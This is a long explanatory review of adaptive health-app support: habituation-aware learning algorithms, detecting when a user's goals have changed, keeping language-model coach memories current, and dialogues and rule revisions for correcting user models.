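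The guarantee is also less relevant to long-term support than it may seem. ROGUE-TS picks whichever option looks best now, and the proof compares it with an oracle that chooses in the same way. In the 200-step example, that oracle would also send a prompt every day, so an algorithm could match it perfectly and still earn 667 steps in total. Modelling habituation lets the app estimate how much a prompt's effect has weakened, but the app must also plan ahead to decide when to pause prompts.

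ROGUE-TS does better when it can rotate between prompts that lose their freshness separately. With two prompts like the one in the example, it would always switch to the fresher one, so each would go unused every second day, and the user would take about 118 extra steps a day. This assumes that people tire of particular messages. If they tire of the phone buzzing instead, both prompts weaken together and rotation does not help.

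Pulick (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, models the patient's capacity to engage with treatment, which is broader than the freshness of a message. This capacity changes with what the system recommends and whether the patient followed earlier recommendations, and it determines the chance that the patient will follow the next one. So an ambitious recommendation that the patient skips could make later ones less likely to succeed. Pulick also proves that regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions. According to Liu and colleagues, the method plans for the future consequences of its choices.

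### What ROGUE-TS achieved on two datasets

Li and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated people whose behaviour they fitted to real data. One dataset came from a micro-randomised trial with office workers. Every 30 minutes during the working day, the software sent a prompt to stand, a prompt to move, or nothing. The reward was how much sitting time fell between the half hour before the decision and the half hour after it. Each simulation ran for 1,000 decisions, or about 12 working weeks at 16 decisions a day, although Li and colleagues describe it as about a month.

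ROGUE-TS gained nearly one more minute of standing per half hour than "the next best algorithm", which the paper does not clearly identify. This may be one of the two methods that do not model habituation, because the paper also describes ROGUE-TS as still catching up at the end with ROGUE-UCB, an older method for the same model.

The other dataset came from 43 people with bipolar disorder who logged their mood twice a day for six weeks. In the simulation, each method chose among three types of psychological exercise and was rewarded for a fall in depressive symptoms. Over ten simulated months, both ROGUE algorithms did much better than the other two methods. The main text calls this dataset a micro-randomised trial too, but the appendix describes a self-monitoring study. Self-monitoring data without randomised prompts would be of little use for estimating how prompts lose their effect. The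 simulation also ran about seven times as long as the study behind it, so the results for its later months depend heavily on the model.

### Keeping some randomness

An algorithm that learns quickly soon stops selecting the options that seem worse. This is usually good for the participant, but it leaves researchers with too little data to tell whether a prompt works across the whole group. Li and colleagues therefore add probability clipping, which sets a minimum probability for every option and changes the algorithm's probabilities as little as possible to meet that minimum. With three options and a minimum of 10%, no option's probability can exceed 80%.

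The minimum that researchers need depends on the trial. When A is between 0 and 1, it is

p ≥ (1/T) × [(1 + A)/(1 − A) + 2σ²z²/(N·D²·Δ²)]

where T is the number of decisions per person, N the number of people, σ the noise in the reward, Δ the smallest effect worth detecting, and z a number set by the error rates that the researchers accept. As an illustration, take A = 0.7, σ = D = 1, Δ = 0.4 and 210 decisions, with a 5% risk of a false finding and an 80% chance of detecting real effects. A trial with three options and 15 people then needs a minimum probability of 6.9% for each option. With 60 people it needs 3.7%. Recruiting more people cannot bring it below 2.7%, because the software has to estimate each person's starting state separately.

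In two simulations, one with invented data and one based on the office workers, the unclipped algorithms had low regret but missed the target for detecting effects. The clipped versions reached it and still sent people better-suited prompts than a fully random schedule did. Li and colleagues did not test clipping on the bipolar data.

In the 200-step example, clipping also has an accidental benefit. A short-sighted learner that can send the prompt with at most 90% probability skips it one day in ten, on average. This raises its long-run result from zero to 18 steps a day, though deciding by coin toss each day would give 50.

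### ADAPT, a system designed for 36 weeks

Liu and colleagues have designed a system that tries to account for later downsides from the start. ADAPT is a planned trial with 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients, of whom about 75 will receive activity suggestions from a learning algorithm for 36 weeks. The researchers designed the algorithm to improve how people feel about being active, because earlier studies linked positive feelings about exercise with more activity later.

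Twice a day from Monday to Saturday, the algorithm decides whether to send a suggestion. It learns from a weekly questionnaire with 12 items, each scored from 1 to 7. Over the trial, it makes 432 decisions per person but has only about 36 questionnaire results to learn from. Some results will be missing, and from the third week the app replaces the full questionnaire with a three-item version about half the time.

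To make the most of so little data, the researchers drew a causal diagram of what they think affects what. It has two routes from a suggestion to later feelings about activity. On the benefit route, a suggestion changes how many steps the person takes in the next four hours and how pleasant they expect their next activity to be. Both affect how they feel about activity at the end of the week. On the burden route, too many suggestions make people open the app less, wear the tracker less and skip daily surveys. This makes the app seem less useful to them the following week, which affects how they feel about activity the week after that.

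The app also asks people each week how useful and helpful they find it. When the researchers built a formula to track perceived usefulness, these ratings received a weight of zero because they added no information beyond the other signals. Completing the daily surveys received the largest weight.

A weekly score does not reveal which of the 12 decisions deserves the credit. Liu and colleagues tried three ways to help the algorithm work this out. One adds a separate estimate of how well the coming weeks are likely to go, based only on the person's current feelings about activity and the app's perceived usefulness. This shortens the path by which later results reach earlier decisions. Another adds an early warning about burden to the weekly reward:

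reward = feelings + γ × (new usefulness) − (old usefulness)

Here γ, the weight on the future, is 0.9 per week. If usefulness falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the added part is −0.65. If it stays at 2.0, the added part is −0.2. The algorithm therefore loses 0.45 more points as soon as usefulness falls, before any effect on feelings appears. In theory, the added part affects how soon the algorithm learns about a harm, but not which way of acting is best in the long run.

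The third method, reward redistribution, divides the weekly reward among the 12 decisions. It estimates each decision's share from what happened after it, such as the person's steps and whether they wore the tracker the next morning.

The researchers compared several versions in a simulator before choosing one. They built the simulator with data from 28 of the 43 people who had finished a 12-week pilot trial by late July 2026. They left out eight people with too little data and seven who already felt so positive about exercise that there was little room to improve. Then they ran 200 simulated trials, each with 75 people over 36 weeks.

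Most versions of the algorithm, including the standard version and the one with only the early warning about burden, did no better than sending suggestions at random with a 50% chance each time. The version with the separate estimate of the coming weeks did no better than the standard version, and did slightly worse when suggestions had weak effects. The only version that beat random sending combined the early warning with reward redistribution. Its advantage was small in the simulator as fitted, and became clear only when the researchers made the benefits of suggestions much stronger than the pilot data implied. One version did worse with γ = 0.5, which gives little weight to anything more than two weeks away, than with γ = 0.9.

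The successful version hardly changed how many suggestions people received. It moved some from the afternoon to the morning, so the average probability of a suggestion was about 53% in the morning and 47% in the afternoon. For one simulated person who benefited more in the morning, the morning probability rose to about 71%. So in this simulator, the gain came from better timing within the day, with little rationing.

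The 200-step example suggests one reason random sending is hard to beat. A coin toss provides regular rest without any learning, and in the example it achieves 85% of what the best schedule does.

Liu and colleagues scheduled the 36-week trial to begin in autumn 2026, but it is unclear whether it had begun by early December. The registry entry reproduced in BiotechHunter's *ADAPT Micro-Randomized Trial* is for the pilot, which was due to enrol 60 people from May 2025. Even someone who joined the new trial at the start of autumn would not finish before June 2027.

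### How much depends on the assumed model

One objection to these methods is that they assume what a team most needs to find out. A team using ROGUE-TS has to specify how a prompt's state falls and recovers, although not where it starts. ADAPT relies on a diagram drawn by experts, and its simulator follows the same diagram. When fitting the simulator, the researchers also nudged some estimates towards the directions they expected, for instance that a high recent dose makes suggestions less effective. A simulator built this way can show only that an algorithm works if the designers' assumptions are correct.

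The simulator reproduced the pilot fairly well. Between 90% and 98% of the real measurements fell within the ranges it gave for each person. But the researchers had built it using data from those same people and weeks. The pilot could not test the simulator's predictions for weeks 13 to 36, when slow-building burden would matter most.

The harm a wrong model does depends on what is wrong with it. Suppose that in the 200-step example each rest day closes only 10% of the gap, not the 30% the model assumes. The best schedule is then to send support every third day, which gives 29 steps a day. A team that relied on the 30% figure and sent it every second day would get 27, so an error of this size hardly matters.

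A mistake about the shape of habituation can matter much more. The example assumes that a daily prompt eventually stops working. If its freshness never fell below 35%, daily sending would settle at 70 steps a day, more than any other schedule in the table. The team would then have rationed a prompt that worked best when sent every day, at least if it caused no burden.

The best way to find out whether frequent messages weaken people's response is to vary how many they get in real use and follow them for months. *Text messages to promote physical activity in patients*, by Stevens, Jeganathan and colleagues, describes the VALENTINE study, a trial with cardiac rehabilitation patients. Four times a day for six months, the trial randomised whether to send a text message to each patient's smartwatch. Random sending produces some busy weeks and some quiet ones, so these data can help show whether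 the response to a message falls after several in a row and how quickly it returns.

### Fixed schedules and limits chosen by users

Most existing systems use fixed rules to time their support rather than learning when to act. *Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Weight Management Among Adults With Excess Body Weight* (Koh, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 35 studies of adaptive weight-management support, of which 24 used fixed rules to decide when to act and 11 used machine learning. One such rule sends a notification when the calories a person has logged exceed their daily limit. The interventions lasted from 14 days to 12 months.

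Such a rule responds to the person's situation but does not limit how often they are notified. Someone who exceeds the limit every day gets a notification every day, so the people who struggle most habituate fastest. A cap, such as no more than three notifications a week, would prevent this.

Fixed schedules are easy to explain and check, and they work from the first day, when a learning algorithm has almost no data about the user. However, they treat all users the same, though one may tire of a prompt within a week and another may welcome it for a year. Learned timing could in principle serve both, but the ADAPT simulations suggest that an algorithm that makes two decisions a day and receives one outcome a week may need most of a year to learn a user's modest preference for mornings.

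Users can also set limits themselves. They know about a new baby or a week of exams before any sensor could detect a change. In ADAPT, participants can temporarily turn suggestions off, which prevents the algorithm from sending any. Liu and colleagues did not test whether limits chosen by users work better than learned timing. Users are probably better judges of burden than of habituation, since it is easier to notice being annoyed by suggestions than to notice that one has stopped paying attention to them.

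A sensible starting point for most services is a sparse, partly random schedule, with a cap that the user can change and an off switch that is easy to find. An algorithm can then choose the best moments to send prompts within the cap. Before relying on the algorithm, the team should check that it does better than random sending at the same average rate, because a comparison with sending nothing would mix the effect of the timing with the effect of the prompts themselves.

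The algorithm should not be able to raise the cap, and it should earn no reward when a user raises it. The team should also watch for users lowering the cap, because the team can then learn about burden on the day the user feels it, whereas ADAPT has to infer burden from skipped surveys and an unworn tracker.

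## Noticing from data that a user's needs have changed

Skipped surveys and an unworn tracker may mean an app has become a burden. They may also mean the user is on holiday, wants something different now, or exercises happily without help. Each case calls for a different response, and the app usually has to choose one before the user has explained why.

### What an app can observe without asking

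Several kinds of evidence are available, and all of them are ambiguous.

- Missed actions. John skips his Monday run. He may have lost interest in running, or he may have gone swimming without logging it.
- Ignored prompts. The user may find them annoying, may have left the phone in another room, or may already have walked.
- An unworn device. A broken strap and a decision to quit both produce days with zero steps.
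- Skipped surveys. People skip them when they are busy, when the questions bore them, and when they would rather not report a bad week.
- Altered routines. A walk that moves from 7 a.m. to noon could follow a new job, darker mornings or the arrival of a dog.
- Remarks in conversation. "I'm done with running" can mean for today or for good, and some remarks are not about the user at all. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaMem-v2*, tested language models on simulated chat histories. The models answered correctly 42% of the time about users' own preferences, but only 17.5% of the time when they had to tell other people's preferences from the user's.

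Combinations are more informative than single signals. The table shows what each explanation would usually look like.

| Explanation | Activity on the tracker | Response to prompts | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed goal | Falls, or moves to another activity | Low, especially for the old goal | Lasts until the support changes |
| Bad week | Falls | Low | Recovers without help |
| Annoyance with the app | Often steady | Quick dismissals, muting, skipped surveys | Worsens with more prompts |
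| No more need for support | Steady or rising | Low | Holds up when prompts stop |

The table is only a rough guide, and it depends heavily on the tracker. If the user stops wearing the tracker, the activity column is blank and all four explanations can look the same.

### One silent week, then another

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a user's goal has changed. A silent week, with no responses and no recorded activity, has a probability of 0.6 if the goal has changed and 0.15 if it hasn't. After one silent week, the chance of a changed goal is

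(0.10 × 0.6) ÷ (0.10 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.15) = 0.06 ÷ 0.195 ≈ 31%

So after one silent week, the goal has probably not changed, even though silence is four times as likely after a change. If a second silent week is independent evidence, the app multiplies by 0.6 and 0.15 again, and the chance that the goal has changed rises to 0.036 ÷ 0.05625 = 64%.

A two-week holiday breaks the independence assumption because it causes both silent weeks. Flu, exams and a lost charger do the same. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the user is away for the whole fortnight and silent whatever their goal, and that the overall probability of silence in any one week, holidays included, is still 0.6 if the goal has changed and 0.15 if it hasn't. The probability of two silent weeks is then 0.368 if the goal has changed and 0.061 if it hasn't, compared with 0.36 and 0.0225 under independence. After two silent weeks,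 the chance that the goal has changed is now only 40%. If the user had entered the holiday in the app, the silence would not be evidence about the goal, and the chance would stay at 10%.

A silent week is weaker evidence of a changed goal if the user is often silent anyway. For someone who is silent one week in three, it raises the chance of a changed goal only from 10% to 17%.

The starting figure should also depend on what has happened to the user. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named new experiences they had planned and six preferences that each one might affect, then rated those preferences before the experience and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the experiences, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. An app that started from 17.5% would reach 46% after one silent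 week and 77% after two independent ones. But the study covered everyday preferences such as food and planning, and some of the movement may be noise in people's ratings.

### Telling a change from ordinary variation

Most signals are less clear than total silence. Suppose a user averages 7,000 steps a day, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 2,000, and the average then drops to 5,000. Every Sunday the app checks whether its estimate of the average is below 6,000.

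A recent-data window averages the last few days and discards everything older. A forgetting factor keeps all the data but gives old days less and less weight:

new estimate = λ × old estimate + (1 − λ) × today's steps

A day loses half its weight in about a week when λ is 0.9, and in about five weeks when λ is 0.98. The table assumes that daily values vary independently and follow a bell curve.

| Method | False alarms per year | Days until the estimate typically crosses the line |
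|---|---|---|
| 7-day window | 4.8 | 4 |
| Forgetting factor, λ = 0.9 | 0.8 | 7 |
| 28-day window | 0.2 | 14 |
| Forgetting factor, λ = 0.98 | Almost none | 35 |

Waiting for the next Sunday can add a delay of up to six days. If this user's routine changes once every two years, the 7-day window produces about ten false alarms for each real change.

Change-point detection looks for when the pattern shifted. One common method keeps a running total of how far each day falls short of 6,000 steps. Days above 6,000 reduce the total, but it can never go below zero. In normal times it stays near zero, and after the drop it grows by about 1,000 a day. If the app raises an alarm at 10,000, it will detect the drop after about ten days and average one false alarm every two and a half years. Lowering the threshold to 8,000 shortens detection to about eight days but increases false alarms to roughly one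 every 11 months. The method also gives an approximate start date for the drop, which the team can compare with the dates of app updates or of a house move the user mentioned.

The real false alarm rate will be higher than these figures because days are not independent: a cold or a wet fortnight can lower step counts for many days in a row. Gradual change, on the other hand, can go undetected. If the user's daily average falls by 100 steps each week, each month's average is only about 400 steps below the previous month's, too little to trigger an alarm that needs a drop of 1,000. After 20 weeks, the user is walking 2,000 fewer steps a day. The app therefore needs to compare recent data with a fixed early baseline as well as with last month.

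HeartSteps II, a year-long trial of the walking app, sets each week's goal from the user's activity the week before. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* (Spruijt-Metz, Marlin and colleagues, 2022) explains that the goal is the previous week's active minutes plus 20, up to a maximum of 150. Someone who falls ill and manages only 10 minutes gets a goal of 30. This is a reasonable adjustment for illness, and users can change the goal in a weekly review. But the rule adapts to a change without detecting it, so if a user slowly gives up, the goal keeps falling and the system never flags the decline.

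### Modelling one person at a time

A model of a particular person can reduce false alarms by accounting for ordinary variation. For example, if including weekends and weather reduced the unexplained variation in step count from 2,000 steps to 1,500, the 7-day window would give about two false alarms a year instead of five. However, the model needs weeks or months of data from that person before it can do this.

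De La Torre, El Mistiri and colleagues (2025), in *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior*, built such models for ten HeartSteps II participants. A dynamic Bayesian network describes which variables affect which others from one day to the next, and how strongly. In simplified form, the part for walking is

steps today = a × steps yesterday + b × app pages viewed + c × busyness + d × weekend + e × messages + f × temperature + constant

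Steps are per minute of tracker wear, and busyness comes from a daily survey. Each participant has their own values for a to f.

All ten people viewed more app pages on days with more messages. Four of the five Hispanic or Latino participants and one of the five non-Hispanic White participants also walked more when they viewed more pages, though the researchers call this comparison exploratory. Individual differences matter more than group differences for detecting change. One person walked less on busy days and another walked more, so a low step count on a busy day is unusual only for the second.

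The causes behind these links are less certain. People may open the app because they have walked and want to see their progress. Messages had a slightly negative direct link with steps, possibly because the app sends some of them only after 40 minutes with fewer than 150 steps, so inactive days produce more messages. The effect sizes are also hard to believe, because the paper equates one extra page view with at least 6.7 more steps per minute of wear. Over ten hours of wear, that is about 4,000 steps, while participants averaged about 6,200 a day at the start.

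The model has three limits as a detector of changed needs. First, it assumes that the relationships stay the same over time, so it cannot detect a change in them. De La Torre and colleagues suggest extensions that could, such as hidden Markov models, in which a person moves between unobserved states like "engaged" and "disengaged". Second, they chose participants with less than 40% missing data, which excludes many of the people who stop providing data. Third, the method assumes that the recorded data can account for why other data are missing, which is false if people take off the tracker because they have stopped exercising.

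### How a language-model coach remembers

A coach built on a language model can also learn from what users tell it, usually by storing short notes, as Google's Ask Coach does. When a user next makes a request, the software looks for notes that resemble it and gives them to the model along with the request.

Outdated notes can easily remain in such a store. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they enjoy cycling to work and, months later, that they have broken a leg playing basketball. The second remark does not mention cycling, so the software may keep both notes as current. When the user later asks for a commuting plan, the software may suggest cycling because the request resembles the cycling note more closely than the one about the injury.

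Chao and colleagues tested 400 such conflicts. A memory system called LightMem compared new evidence with the three most similar old notes. The outdated note was among those three in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of these outdated notes for updating.

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *HabitusMem* that overwriting old notes erases the difference between a preference that has changed and one that the user has merely withdrawn. If a coach replaces "runs three times a week" with "does not run" in its notes on a user called John, it also loses the fact that he wants to return to running when his knee heals. For each belief, their system records the claim, the evidence for it, the situations where it applies, and whether it is active, replaced or withdrawn. John's note might record that he avoids running, that he said so in March after injuring his knee, that this applies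 until his physiotherapist clears him, and that the belief is still active.

In one test, these extra labels raised accuracy by only one or two percentage points over plain notes. Most of the gain came from training the software to pick out what mattered for the current request. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) also recommends marking the status of old notes, and warns that an outdated note can influence an answer even when the model recognises the newer one.

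### Tests of whether models keep up

*Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes the first PersonaMem test, in which leading models picked the correct reply from four options about half the time. They scored 60–70% on recalling facts and tracking changes, but 30–50% on using the user's latest situation in a reply.

In the second version, *PersonaMem-v2*, users mostly reveal their preferences indirectly, for example through an email they want polished. Leading models scored 37–48%. They averaged 40% on stable preferences and 35% on changing ones, though scores on the latter varied widely between models. A small model trained to keep a short, readable memory reached 55.2%. In November 2026, Lu and colleagues reported 56.9% for a large open-weight model given the full history and 53.7% with their compact memory.

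STALE measures noticing a change separately from acting on it. The best general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. When a new remark directly replaced an old fact, it recognised the change 92% of the time if asked outright, but scored only 30% if the question assumed that the old fact was still true. "What should I eat before my Monday runs?" is a question of the second kind if the user no longer does those runs.

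Chao and colleagues also built a memory system that checks old notes as soon as new evidence arrives and marks them as current, outdated, replaced or uncertain. This raised a weaker model's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. But the requests a coach is likely to get most often are ordinary ones that mention neither the old fact nor the new one. On these, the weaker model scored 32–43% with the system, while Gemini scored 55–71% without it.

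HorizonBench gives models six months of simulated conversation, then asks questions with five possible answers, one of which reflects the user's outdated preference. The best of 25 models scored 52.8%, and all 25 chose the outdated answer more often than they would have if their mistakes had been spread evenly across the wrong answers. The questions are unusually hard because the researchers kept only those that five models had answered wrongly without the full history. In some cases, the user mentions a life event but never reveals the new preference, so even an attentive friend might guess wrong. For two of the newest models, supplying only the relevant conversations did not help, but adding a single sentence stating the change raised scores by 11 to 22 points. This is a strong argument for asking the user, since a short answer can supply that sentence.

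Evidence from real people also supports asking users. For *JARVIS-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 28 to 44 days of daily logs from 42 people and added synthetic events to fill the gaps. Models then predicted each person's answers to 100 four-option questions about their preferences. The best score from the log alone was 55.0%. With a personal profile and a vague summary of the person's survey answers, GPT-6 Astra reached 73.2%. The test did not examine changes in preferences, but it shows that a month of logged behaviour leaves out much about what a person prefers.

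Some published scores are much higher because the task is different. *Towards Proactive Personalization of LLMs through Profile Customization for Individual Users* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents PersonalAgent, which builds a user profile one message at a time. It scored 87.5% on ALOE, which tests whether a model can infer preferences, and 78.8% on PrefEval, which also tests whether it can keep them through unrelated conversation. Neither test measures whether the model would notice a change. ALOE-Unseen is more relevant to a coach because the profile lacks necessary information and the model should ask for it. PersonalAgent scored 68.4% on this test, against 34.7% for the same model without the training.

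### When to ignore, wait, reduce support or ask

Whether to ask the user if their goal has changed depends on how much harm a mistake would do as well as how likely it is. Suppose a question causes the user one unit of annoyance, and another week of support for an abandoned goal causes three. Asking is then worthwhile when the chance of a changed goal is above one in three. In the earlier example, the app would wait after one silent week, when the chance is 31%, and ask after two, when it is 40% even allowing for a possible holiday.

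A workable rule for most services is:

- Ignore a gap with a known and temporary cause, such as a holiday the user has entered or a flat battery. Keep the user model as it is and start counting again when the user returns.
- Wait if the chance of a changed goal is below the threshold and a delay would do little harm. Set a date to look again.
- Reduce support if activity is steady but responses are falling, or if the user starts muting prompts. Fewer prompts suit both an annoyed user and one who no longer needs help, so the app does not have to know which it is. If activity then falls, the user may still need some of the prompts.
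- Ask if the chance is above the threshold, or if the likely explanations call for different support. Ask immediately after any hint of injury, illness or a change of medicine, however low the probability.

An app should never change a user's recorded goal just because the user has stopped responding. If John doesn't respond for two weeks, the app can pause its prompts to run, but it should keep "wants to run" as his goal until he says otherwise.

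## Asking users and correcting the user model

If an app's data don't show whether John still wants to run, the app has to ask him. The question may annoy him, and the app still has to determine which part of its user model to change based on his answer.

### How an alignment dialogue runs

In *AI Alignment Dialogues*, Chen and colleagues divide an alignment dialogue into five steps, though a short conversation may skip some of them.

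1. One side starts. The system may ask about something unexpected in the user's behaviour or hold a scheduled check-in, and the user can start whenever their needs change.
2. The two discuss the support itself. They might move or cancel a session, or the system might try to persuade the user to keep to the plan.
3. If that is not enough, the system asks about motives, such as why the user avoids running in the rain and what matters to them.
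4. The system updates the user model, or leaves it alone if it has learned nothing lasting.
5. The conversation ends when the support fits again, or earlier if more persuasion would only annoy the user.

If John moves Monday's run to Wednesday, the dialogue can end after the second step. Asking about motives takes more of his time, but the answer may apply more widely. If he skipped the run because he values comfort, the system could also stop suggesting bicycle rides in the rain.

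People who discussed such dialogues with Chen and colleagues often asked why the system didn't simply learn by watching them. The researchers suspect a three-way trade-off, in which tracking reduces users' privacy, questions take effort to answer, and a system that tracks and asks little will often give the wrong advice.

### How people react to the questions

The earliest evidence comes from the two focus groups in which 13 people read scripts about John. *AI Alignment Dialogues* and *Acquiring Semantic Knowledge for User Model Updates* both report on these groups, so they count as one study. The groups, of seven and six people, met online for about 90 minutes. In the six scenarios, John faced bad weather, a low mood, a birthday party, a wish for different activities, advice that suited him only by accident, and a system that kept pushing him to exercise after he had refused. Each scenario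 had one or two scripts, which differed in who started the conversation, how deep the questions went and how the system reacted when John didn't follow his plan.

Participants mostly wanted the system to start the conversation, as long as the user could contribute. When a user refused a suggestion, they preferred a system that offered an alternative, such as another day or less exercise, to one that simply accepted the refusal. Wording mattered a great deal. One person objected to the term "cheat meal", and another found it annoying to hear "you set this goal". A third said they would uninstall an app that kept going after being told to stop.

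Most participants disliked the scripts that asked further questions about values, even when they understood the purpose. Chen and colleagues report that such questions left people confused, disoriented or annoyed. One participant said that being asked to weigh health against comfort "just gives me guilt". Scripts that only acknowledged John's values were received no better, because they sounded sarcastic or passive-aggressive.

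Chen and colleagues suggest several possible explanations but did not test them. Values may be too abstract, the conversation may become personal too quickly, or the timing may be wrong. People may also hear a request for reasons as a demand to justify themselves, especially from software that talks like a person. Each explanation would call for a different remedy. If timing is the problem, the app should ask on a quiet Sunday rather than ten minutes after a missed run. If people feel pressed to justify themselves, the app should first explain what it will do with the answer.

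Participants also found it weird when the system asked whether a missed session was a one-off. This is awkward for designers, because the answer determines whether the user model should change.

No single style suited everyone. One participant wanted the system to ask about exercise every time, even on tired days, while another wanted it to move the session without asking. Participants were only imagining John's situation, so someone who has really hurt a knee might react differently and be glad the app asked.

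In a later experiment, people talked to the system themselves. Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2025), in *Why don't you do what you said you would?*, randomly assigned participants to different dialogue strategies. Each person discussed one randomly chosen situation in which someone had not done what they planned. The researchers measured emotions, how accurate and complete the information gathered by the system was, and how participants experienced the dialogue.

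Multiple-choice questions seemed to limit how much people could explain, so the information about their reasons felt less complete. Open questions allowed more detail but took more time and effort, which may have made the dialogue less pleasant. The experiment did not establish how each strategy affects emotions such as guilt, and the researchers call for more work on this. It also measured how complete the information seemed, not whether it led to better support months later.

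A reasonable compromise is to offer a few likely reasons that a user can tap in a second, such as "I'm injured", and a text box for anything else. The list could start with the reasons people discussed in the experiment, which included personal difficulties, competing priorities, tangible results and values.

The user's answer then has to change what the system does. Chen's thesis includes a prototype that turns replies into triples, statements made up of a subject, a relation and an object. For example, "running hurts my knee" might become *running – causes pain in – knee*. The triples form a network that the software can check against medical knowledge before it recommends an activity. The prototype shows that this is technically feasible, but it doesn't show that people who use it exercise more.

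### Revising a user model rule by rule

When the user model consists of explicit rules, it is possible to follow exactly what a correction does. Wolff, de Boer and colleagues, in *Defining an Adaptable Framework for Behaviour Support Agents in Default Logic*, use the same kind of rules as the reminder app described earlier. A default rule has three parts:

prerequisite : justification / conclusion

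If the prerequisite is true and nothing known contradicts the justification, the system draws the conclusion. In these systems the justification and the conclusion are the same, so "dry Tuesday : run / run" means "on a dry Tuesday, advise a run unless something rules it out". Logicians call a complete set of compatible conclusions an extension. Here too, a ranking of the rules helps to choose between several extensions.

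Take a user who likes to run on Tuesdays unless it rains, and otherwise does yoga. The app knows that today is Tuesday and that the user wants at most one workout a day. It has three rules, with the highest-ranked first:

1. Assume that it is not raining.
2. If it is Tuesday and not raining, advise a run.
3. Advise yoga.

When the app has no report of rain, it uses the first rule to assume that it is not raining and the second to advise a run. The limit of one workout then blocks yoga. If the app learns that it is raining, that blocks the first rule, so the second no longer applies and the app advises yoga.

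Now the user hurts a knee and rejects the run. At least four revisions would stop the app from recommending it next Tuesday.

| Revision | Next dry Tuesday | If yoga is impossible that day | When the knee heals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the fact "no running" | Yoga | No workout | Someone has to remember why the ban exists and lift it |
| Rank yoga above running | Yoga | A run | Someone has to reverse the ranking |
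| Withdraw the running rule | Yoga | No workout | Someone has to add the rule and its rank again |
| Make the running rule require a healthy knee | Yoga | No workout | Removing the injury from the facts brings running back |

The app gives the same advice next Tuesday in all four cases, so a good first week does not show that it made the right change. Changing the ranking is the dangerous option because it records the injury as only a preference for yoga, and the app will recommend running on the injured knee as soon as yoga is unavailable.

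The last revision takes more work, because this system cannot edit a rule in place. Following the procedure that Wolff and colleagues use to add rain to a model, the app would:

- add "injured knee" to the current facts
- add a rule to assume that the knee is healthy unless the facts show otherwise
- withdraw the old running rule
- add a new one that requires a healthy knee as well as a dry Tuesday
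- rank the new rule above yoga.

If a physiotherapist recommends swimming, the app can also add the rule "if it is Tuesday and the knee is injured, advise a swim" and rank it above yoga. It then advises swimming on Tuesdays, with yoga as the fallback. Once the user reports that the knee has healed, the app removes one fact, the knee injury, and advises Tuesday runs again.

To choose the right revision, the app must identify what was wrong with its advice. Wolff and colleagues propose a dialogue for this in *Interactive Explanations to Resolve Misalignments in Behaviour Support Agents*. The app states its goal, the recommended action and the relevant circumstances, and the user picks the part that is wrong. If the app had treated that part as certain, it shows the facts behind it and lets the user remove any that are false. If the part was an assumption, the app asks what the user would prefer,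 then looks for why it did not reach that result. The cause might be a preference, a missing condition or a missing rule.

The dialogue could lead the injured runner to the wrong repair. Suppose the user picks "run" as the mistake and replies "anything except a run". The app already has yoga as an acceptable alternative, so under the proposed steps it should present yoga, explain that the user's ranking put running first, and offer to change the ranking. If the user agrees, the app never records the knee injury. Also asking "If you couldn't do yoga, would you want to run?" would catch this mistake. Wolff and colleagues have not yet tested the dialogue with users.

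A revision can also delete something unintentionally. *Using Default Logic to Create Adaptable User Models for Behavior Support Agents* (Wolff, de Boer and colleagues) describes a scheduling app that treats "exercise once a day" as a fixed goal. When the user is too sick to exercise, the app adds "no jogging and no gym today" to its facts. This contradicts the goal, so the app has to give up either the goal or the statement that the goal requires exercise. It then advises reading, which is sensible for a sick day. But removing the sick-day fact a week later does not restore what the app gave up, so the user may lose the exercise goal unless the app kept a copy.

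When a request is less definite, the app can make a gentler update. If the user only wants to know whether they can avoid jogging, the app can keep its existing schedules and add one with the gym in the morning and reading in the afternoon.

Wolff and colleagues prove that removing a rule from a working model always leaves at least one set of conclusions that respects the ranking. Adding a rule can create a circular dependency that leaves none, so the software should check new rules before accepting them. Passing a logical check does not make a change safe, because the check would still let a user delete the requirement for a healthy knee. Wolff and colleagues say that a real system would also need controls to keep users safe and the advice effective.

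### Correcting a language-model coach's memory

A coach built on a language model usually has no rules of this kind for the user to inspect. It relies on chats and stored notes, and a mistaken note can affect its advice for months.

Bhatia, a reviewer, describes such a case. Bhatia once asked Google's health coach whether it was fine to take the supplements magnesium and glutathione together before bed. Almost every evening afterwards, the coach asked whether Bhatia was keeping to the routine. A colleague noticed the same behaviour, and Bhatia found similar complaints on Reddit. In August 2026, Bhatia could find no list of what the coach remembered and no way to make it forget something. These are anecdotes, but they show how a memory fault can also limit what the coach learns later, since Bhatia now hesitates to ask it about health.

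An earlier preview of the coach did have such a list. Google's *Personal health coach built with Gemini* explains that the software saved details such as past injuries and favourite exercises as "Coach Notes", which users could read and delete. Deleting a chat did not delete the notes made from it, so a user who wanted to remove a record of an old injury had to check both the chats and the notes.

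The controls for the newer Google Health version are different. In June 2026 Google explained how users could read their chats and delete one or all of them, but it described no list of remembered facts. The company also says that users can change their details or goals through a simple conversation. Other controls limit the coach without correcting it:

- Users can turn off its notifications.
- An August update, which 9to5Google reported, lets them remove its insights from the app's main tab.
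- They can switch the coach off altogether, as Persaud (2026), in *Don't like Google Health's AI Coach?*, points out. Google keeps the data from the period of use until the user deletes it.

None of these controls would have shown Bhatia that the coach had mistaken a question for a habit. Android Authority reported in May that Google planned to improve memory for preferences and add more detailed deletion controls, but better memory does not help if the remembered fact is wrong.

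Other products show that an editable memory is practical. WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, has a "My Memory" page that sorts the information its coach stores into categories such as goals, preferences and health history. *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google gave users of Gemini, its general assistant, a way to see and edit what it stores about them. Bhatia had already started taking health questions to Gemini instead of the coach.

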